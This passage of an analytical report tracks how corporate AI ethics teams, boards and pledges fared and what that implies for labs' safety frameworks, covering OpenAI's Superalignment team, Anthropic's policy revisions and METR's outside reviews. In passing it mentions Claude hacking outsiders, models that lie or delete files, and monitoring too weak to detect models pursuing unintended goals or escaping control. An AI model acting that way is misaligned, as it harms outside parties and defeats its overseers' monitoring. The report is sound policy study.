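| Team | Twitter: machine learning ethics | None | Closed in 2022 | Unclear | Advice | Photo-cropping audit |
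| Board | DeepMind: ethics board | None | Unknown | Secret | Reportedly control of any AGI | None known |
| Board | DeepMind Health: review panel | None | Closed in 2018 | Nine members, £50,000 a year at first | Advice | Two public reports |
| Board | Google: advisory council | Four meetings in 2019 | Closed in 2019 | Eight members | Advice | None |
| Board | Axon: AI ethics board | None | Closed; most members resigned in 2022 | 12 or 13 members | Advice | No face recognition on body cameras |
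| Pledge | Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | None | Reversed in 2025 | None | Reviewers applied it | Contributed to dropping a Pentagon bid |
| Pledge | IBM: facial recognition | None | Disputed | None | IBM's own word | End of a general-purpose product |
| Pledge | Amazon: facial recognition | One year | In force, extended | None | Terms bind customers | Ban on most police face matching |
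| Pledge | Microsoft: facial recognition | Until a national law | In force | None | Terms bind customers | Ban on use by US police departments |

Programs that funded outsiders or ran in-house projects lasted best. Of these nine, three continue, two were completed, one was absorbed, one closed and two have unclear outcomes. Ethics teams were much less likely to last as separate units. Two of nine continue, six were absorbed and one closed. No outside board is known to have survived, and two of the four pledges are in force.

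### How little nine teams can prove

Two of the nine ethics teams survived, or 22%. Assuming every team had the same underlying chance of lasting this long, a 95% interval gives the range of chances that fit reasonably well with this result. The Wilson interval is a standard version that works for small samples. Here n = 9, p = 2/9 and z = 1.96, the usual value for 95%.

- The middle of the range is (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.222 + 0.213) / 1.427 = 0.305.
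- The margin on each side is z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = (1.96 × 0.176) / 1.427 = 0.242.

The share of such teams that last could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 55%. Even the contrast with projects and funding, where five of the seven known outcomes were good, is fairly weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about one in eight that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

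The real uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats the teams as a random sample of independent cases. These teams are famous or well documented, and seven of the nine belonged to Google's parent company, Microsoft or Meta, where the same executives could decide what happened to more than one team. The definition of survival matters even more, since counting absorbed teams as survivors raises the share from two in nine to eight in nine.

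### Eight explanations

There are too few cases to prove why some programs lasted, but each of the eight obvious explanations has a counterexample, which shows that it isn't enough by itself.

| Possible reason for lasting | A case that supports it | A case that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit with the company's products | Google's flood warnings give people a reason to use Search and Maps | The Planetary Computer Hub ran on Microsoft's own cloud, and Microsoft closed it |
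| Low cost | Microsoft had no US police customers to lose when it made its pledge | Google's council wanted about four days from each member and lasted nine days |
| Power to delay a launch | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI outlived its advisory team | Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed launches and still lost its separate existence |
| A legal duty | Meta changed how it delivers housing ads under a legal settlement | Meta broke up its Responsible AI team after the team had turned to legal compliance |
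| A written term | Amazon's program with NSF ran for all three planned rounds | The Partnership on AI has no end date and has lasted ten years |
| An executive sponsor | Microsoft's president helps lead the council above the Office of Responsible AI | A DeepMind co-founder created the health panel, which lasted under three years |
| Public attention | IBM's little-noticed program ended without an announcement | Public protest brought down Google's council |
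| No general layoffs | Twitter fired its ethics team while cutting about half its staff | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI survived the 2023 layoffs |

Fit with a company's products better explains which programs lasted if it means helping sales, as the free data catalog did, rather than just using the company's technology, as the Hub did. This explains the projects fairly well but not the ethics teams, since improving Google's products didn't protect its Ethical AI team.

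Microsoft's two teams are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since they worked under the same principles and went through the same layoffs. The team with binding rules survived. But executives may have given it that power because they already wanted to keep it, in which case their support explains both the power and the survival. Google's record suggests a different explanation, that a required step in approving products may be harder to get rid of than the team that carries it out. Google folded its review team into trust and safety, yet an ethics review apparently stopped the drone-swarm bid two years later.

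This comparison overstates the benefit of written terms. Amazon's program had to last only three rounds of grants to count as completed, while an open-ended team founded in 2018 had to last eight years to count as continuing.

### What ethics staff told researchers

Interviews with people who do this work help explain why advisory teams are fragile. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics at large companies with offices in California. Nearly all named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. One said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money." That argument can work during a scandal, but it is probably weaker two years later, when the team can't point to the scandals it prevented.

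*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found the same dependence on pressure in interviews with 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Most commonly, organizations acted only when the media or regulators pushed them. Fourteen of the 26 people worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a product. Based on the interviews and a workshop, the researchers recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a project. Two of the four researchers were affiliated with the Partnership on AI, which is one of the 26 cases in this report.

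The most detailed account of how influence is lost comes from Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and found three main obstacles:

- Product launches came first. Product teams were usually friendly, but they often asked for advice after training a model, when a serious change would miss the deadline.
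- Companies rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue or time spent on a site. An intern who wanted to slow a product down had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone, and never saw anyone manage that.
- Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern's team had three bosses in three months.

Staff responded by finding allies and changing their language. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers make a better product. This sometimes worked, but the result depended on who was involved. A director outside the field told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, even though academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

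The third obstacle matters for the six absorbed teams. If ethics staff get things done mainly through personal relationships, moving them to another department can weaken their work even when nobody loses a job.

Later research is more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working on AI in industry, published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, a test for bias was often one employee's initiative. Since 2023, more studies have described formal procedures, specialist jobs and documentation that counts toward an employee's performance rating. So the work seems to have become more routine in the same years that Microsoft, Meta and Twitter closed well-known teams. That gives some support to the companies' claim that closing a team needn't end the work, although the review also covers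 many other companies.

More than 120 of the 161 papers still reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues concluded that the work lasts better as part of existing product reviews and launch decisions than as a separate activity. They also found that staff use current and expected laws to win money and support. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a 2023 policy brief by Ali, Christin and colleagues based on their interviews, likewise argued that regulation could give leaders a reason to take ethics seriously and protect the staff who raise problems.

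This evidence describes obstacles well but measures them poorly. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused to take part because of secrecy agreements or legal advice. Only two of the 161 papers in the later review reported controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft. Nobody has tested whether a team with a veto lasts longer than a similar team without one.

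### Two of 14 projects

A social project can last inside a company without being useful outside it. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, international organizations and government agencies about 14 AI projects. Only two of the projects were deployed, meaning people used the system in the real world.

Short-term funding was a common reason that projects did not last. In one project, a technology company chose from several ideas and passed over the one its partner organization considered a priority. The grant paid for three months of help from a student research team, which published a paper about its model, but the organization never used the model. In another project, an organization that wanted to estimate grassland quality lost its technical support when the money ran out after a year.

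The two successes were a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and a platform for detecting election misinformation. In both, the organization started with a specific need, helped lead the project and had its staff trained. The organization behind the misinformation platform hired a software company rather than receiving the work as a gift, and chose a simple statistical model over an advanced one. Initiating the project was not enough, since five other interviewees had also initiated theirs and had seen no deployment.

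Two in 14 can't be read as a failure rate for corporate programs, because most of the partners were universities, only about a third of the interviewees worked with companies, and some projects were still under way. The sample may also overrepresent successful projects, since the researchers looked for ones with a public presence. Google's Impact Challenge gave much larger grants, and at least five of its 20 projects were in use years later.

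The interviews also give a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys. When a project fell short, the partners lowered their expectations and valued what they had learned or the publicity. A company could therefore accurately report that its partners found a project worthwhile even if nobody used the software.

### The ethics washing charge

Critics explain the whole record more simply, as ethics washing. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) reports that many of them see tech ethics as a way for companies to protect their autonomy and profits. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, examines whether ethics is a binding constraint or an asset for the company's reputation. On this view, flood maps would outlast ethics boards because they never stop a company from making a sale.

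*Technology Ethics in Action* includes the argument that ethical work a company orders, pays for and keeps private will mainly serve the company, whatever the researchers intend. The company sets the limits of their job and chooses which outsiders to fund. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, made a similar accusation against the Partnership on AI in 2019. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* recounts his criticism that its recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda" by treating political questions about criminal justice as technical ones.

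Some programs produced public goods. Ecologists use MegaDetector, anyone can download Climate TRACE's data, and Full Fact owns its software. These benefits remain even if the company also wanted good publicity. But they answer only part of the criticism, because free software for ecologists can't show whether a company restrained its own products, which was the purpose of the ethics teams, boards and pledges.

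Another possible explanation is that companies close ordinary projects all the time. The interviews support this, since constant reorganization frustrated product teams as well as ethics staff. But the companies don't publish how often they break up other teams of 10 to 40 people, so nobody can tell whether absorbing six of the nine teams is unusual.

The companies reply that moving staff can preserve their work, or even improve it by putting them closer to the developers. Google's drone decision is the best piece of evidence for this. Microsoft's image generator is evidence against it, because its developers left the imitation of living artists off their list of key risks.

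Ali and colleagues consider a plain charge of ethics washing too simple, and their alternative, "decoupling", fits the 26 cases better. Decoupling is a gap between a company's policy, its daily practice and the results. A company can have sincere staff who hold real reviews and fix some products, while its most important launches go ahead much as before. That would explain why Google's ethics researchers could change Gmail's suggested replies but could not publish a paper on language models.

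### What would tell these accounts apart

If companies treat ethics teams like ordinary projects, layoffs should hit them about as hard as other teams of similar size and cost. Twitter's ethics team appears to have been hit harder, since the company closed it altogether while losing around half its staff overall, but Twitter may have closed many other teams too. Comparable figures from Microsoft and Meta would be more informative.

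Testing whether moving staff preserves the work would require tracking the people who moved. If former members of an absorbed team still spend most of their time on the same problems a year later, and product teams still change launches because of them, the company is probably right that the move preserved the work. If most have left or switched to other work, the team was effectively closed.

The timing of regulation is weaker evidence of a company's motives than it seems. If a company runs an ethics program to head off a law, it should spend more when a law looks likely and less when the threat fades. Spending would follow the same pattern if sincere employees were using the coming law to win a budget, as Deng and colleagues found they often do.

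The better evidence that an ethics program influences a company is a decision to give up business without advertising it, like Google's withdrawal from the drone contest. Microsoft's public pledge on police sales is weaker evidence because the company lost no existing customers by making it. A few more secret refusals, especially of products that executives badly wanted, would be stronger evidence than thousands of completed reviews.

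## What the record implies for AI labs' safety commitments

The leading AI labs now make promises about dangers that hardly came up in 2018, such as models that could help someone build a biological weapon or escape their developers' control. Many of these promises are in frontier safety frameworks, in which a lab publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The record of the earlier programs suggests a simple argument about them:

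- Companies' earlier voluntary commitments on AI weakened when they met commercial or political pressure.
- Labs' safety commitments face similar pressure.
- Safety commitments will therefore weaken too.

### Why labs might go the same way

A company can drop a commitment that it made sincerely. The executives who made Google's weapons pledge may well have meant it, and the company kept it for more than six years. Google dropped the pledge when the military was a valuable customer and rivals were willing to sell, so keeping it would have meant giving up much more business than when it was made.

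Labs probably face more commercial pressure than the older companies did. AI for Earth was a sideline for Microsoft, whereas models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Keeping a promise to hold back a model means giving up the most revenue when the model is most capable, which is also when the promise matters most. A lab that waits may lose customers to rivals that release their models, so even executives who want to wait have a reason not to be the first to do so.

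The programs that lasted best, such as flood warnings and research grants, never had to stop a product. A safety framework is worth little unless it sometimes stops one, so these programs are the least useful part of the earlier record for judging the labs' safety commitments.

### Why labs might do better

Safety work often protects the product. Customers will stop paying for a model that deletes their files or lies to them, and a lab whose model helped with a terrorist attack might not survive the lawsuits, so even an executive with no interest in ethics has good reasons to pay for testing and safeguards. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is a partial precedent, because it lasted as a required step in releasing products.

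Labs also employ many people who joined because they worry about AI, and compete hard for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few such conversations the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice, which he calls the "Race to the Top." The account flatters Anthropic, but it fits what happened at Google in 2018, when employees who were hard to replace got the company to give up Project Maven.

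Frameworks are also more specific than the old principles, and more people watch them. Google's 2018 principles included a cost-benefit test that could allow almost anything, while a framework can name a capability and the protections a model must have if it has that capability. Policy researchers and bloggers compare each new version with the last, whereas IBM's Science for Social Good seems to have ended unnoticed.

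### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, to report what their models can and can't do, and to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched each company's own published documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met each indicator. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

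OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. On securing model weights the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. If 11 companies scored zero and none of the others scored above two-thirds, the average is 21% at most.)

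These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A lab also has good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential attackers. Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many because they had no models that made either. The study also can't show whether the promise changed what any company did.

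The findings on trust and safety teams bear directly on the earlier ethics teams. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues checked whether each had a named team with adequate resources or the authority to act. They found evidence of one only at Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, and not at OpenAI, which had the top score.

Companies also kept some promises only minimally. In July 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most of their White House commitments, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders who reported flaws, as promised, but not for reports of tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

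At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below thresholds it had set itself. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic and 11 other companies had frameworks by early 2026. By that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one.

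Twelve frameworks is a decent result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. But publishing a framework takes little effort and is easy to check. It is much harder to check whether a company has held back a model when it should have, because the company sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made one of the few safety promises that specified an amount. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team.

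Both announced in May 2024 that they were leaving. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

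OpenAI could still have caught up, since only ten months of the four years covered by its promise had passed, and it continued to do alignment research. But it had dissolved the team that was supposed to receive the computing power, and it never published figures that would let outsiders check the 20%. Outsiders also couldn't check Google's promise to double its AI ethics staff to 200.

Superalignment also fits poorly with the view that safety work protects the product. The team was studying systems that didn't exist yet, so its work did little for the chatbot OpenAI was selling in 2024, and the team competed with that chatbot for chips. The team counts as absorbed, and OpenAI in effect reversed the pledge.

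### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy set out the protections required at each level of model capability. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the protections weren't ready.

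The promise always had an exception, which grew broader over time. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. The table shows the main changes as Williams and Freund describe them.

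| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if protections weren't ready | No such promise |
| Stopping hostile states from stealing models | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No such duty, and a higher threshold |
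| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Rivals with better protections | No general promise | Significant effort to match them at a similar cost |
| Public reporting | Documents on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company's stated reasons are very close to what the inference predicts.

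Anthropic had another reason for changing its policy. A strict promise can make a company less honest about its own risks. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a threshold could mean expensive new protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

Many outsiders believed that Anthropic had broken its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker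 promises and skip the new reports.

Anthropic openly explained why it dropped its promise to pause, and it offered something in return. But such a promise is useful mainly because it might hold when competitors don't pause. Anthropic dropped this one before anyone could see it work, so it counts as reversed.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) listed new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent changes make sense when AI moves this fast, but anyone checking whether Anthropic met its commitments first has to find out which ones applied at the time.

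The August report disclosed that, for 11 months, the filters that block help with bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic promises to maintain such filters whatever its rivals do, so a company can fail to keep a promise through poor execution, without changing its policy. However, the public learned about the gap from a kind of report that Anthropic had introduced only that year, which supports Williams and Freund's view that the reports are valuable.

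### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic kept another commitment, with much more serious consequences for the company. Its Pentagon contract ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use, and Anthropic refused to give up the two limits.

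President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a risk to its supply chain. The label was a bigger threat than losing the contract, because it could drive away other companies that sell to the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic challenged the government in court, with support from Jeff Dean and other researchers at rival labs.

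This is the strongest evidence against the inference. Anthropic faced commercial and political pressure at the same time, from a customer that could punish it, and did not give way. The refusal may have won it some customers and recruits, as Amodei's theory predicts, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. The facial recognition pledges of 2020 had the same weakness. A written contract did not settle the matter either, because its limits protect the public only if one of the parties is willing to insist on them, and here the customer wanted them weakened.

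Anthropic held firm against the Pentagon but gave way on the pause, probably because refusing a customer costs money, while a lab that pauses could lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic could still build the next model without the Pentagon's business, but it believes it needs to be among the leaders to do any good.

The wider record is mixed. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's retreats, and Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices that he thought far outweighed it. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes both in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's list included the new RSP, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. His own list included strict filters on biology, a delay to the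 Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices, but suspected that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

### What METR could check

Anthropic has also let outsiders examine its claims about risk, chiefly METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

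METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

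This is much more informative than a count of completed reviews, because it gives the public a reason to expect the risk to rise as models improve. However, Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only some wording and details of method.

Anthropic then gave METR more access, announcing on October 15 that it had begun letting six METR staff use nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis, but it could still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted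 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of what it had to leave out, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had rewritten its policy partly to remove the incentive not to declare such crossings. If METR is right, that incentive may not have been the only reason a company would fail to declare one.

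*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has a small staff, and some of them have close social ties to people at the labs, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. The criticism of METR's independence is fair but proves less than Gyges suggests, since METR has been willing to publish unwelcome findings. In May it had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement is the more serious problem. DeepMind's health reviewers were also outspoken, and their panel closed when Google took over the work they were reviewing.

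### What the law adds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has made part of this compulsory since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the power to check them. The report, two of whose contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, calls for better outside evaluation and a response to AI that automates AI research.

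A legal duty to publish and report is much harder to drop than a promise, because no executive can end it in a reorganization. But SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own framework, which the company can rewrite if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law would probably not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause. Its fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a leading lab. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company that takes in $30 billion a year.

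Enforcing companies' own promises can also lead them to promise less, because a careful lawyer would advise a company to keep its ambitious promises out of any document that a court can enforce. Anthropic now has a separate "frontier compliance framework" for its legal duties. Calvin complained that it was weaker than the RSP and had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company, while Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

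### The law Amodei wants

If competition makes safety promises fail, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds every competitor. Williams and Freund argued that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic needed to push harder for regulation. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a way for government to control the overall pace.

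The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days on its own and may lengthen this over time. Those 14 days are less than a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require, and the difference is a rough measure of how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be acting alone.

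Even the 60-day wait may not achieve much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model that forecasts when AI might become superintelligent. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. The result is only as reliable as the forecasting model, but the reasoning behind it is simple and hard to dispute.

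Other critics object to the plan's scope. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause and an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Axios reported in December that the Trump adviser David Sacks had instead called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that the leading companies would write rules that suit themselves.

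A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress earlier in the autumn gives the charge some support. Mowshowitz thought the draft would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. In his November essay, Amodei instead wrote that a federal law should set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with this approach. The bill that Anthropic's lobbyists end up supporting will be better evidence of the company's position than the draft or the essay.

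### Which parts of the argument hold

Two of the four pledges from 2018 and 2020 are still in force. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the underlying rate at which pledges survive runs from 15% to 85%, which is too wide to give a useful probability that a lab will keep a promise.

The record is useful mainly as a guide to how promises weaken. Companies usually narrow a promise, rewrite it, reassign the people responsible for it, or interpret it to allow what they want to do. They rarely break it openly. OpenAI's disbanded team and Anthropic's expanding exception both fit this pattern.

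The objections hold for only some promises. Commercial interest protects testing and filters, but it did not protect research on future systems or the promise to pause. Employees who care about safety can influence a lab, yet Sutskever and Leike led the team that was supposed to get the computing power, and all they could do was leave. More specific promises and closer attention made Anthropic's changes easy to see, an improvement on 2018, but did not prevent them.

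The evidence suggests that a voluntary promise that could make a lab fall behind its rivals will probably become conditional before it stops anything important. A forecast that safety commitments in general will weaken is too broad, because promises that lose a lab one customer can survive, even if that customer is very powerful, and promises to publish information have become stronger since some of them became law.

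Anthropic's 14-day wait will test this forecast, because it delays the research a lab needs to keep up with rivals. If Anthropic still waits when a rival has a better model, the forecast is too pessimistic. An exception for an urgent release would suggest the forecast is about right.
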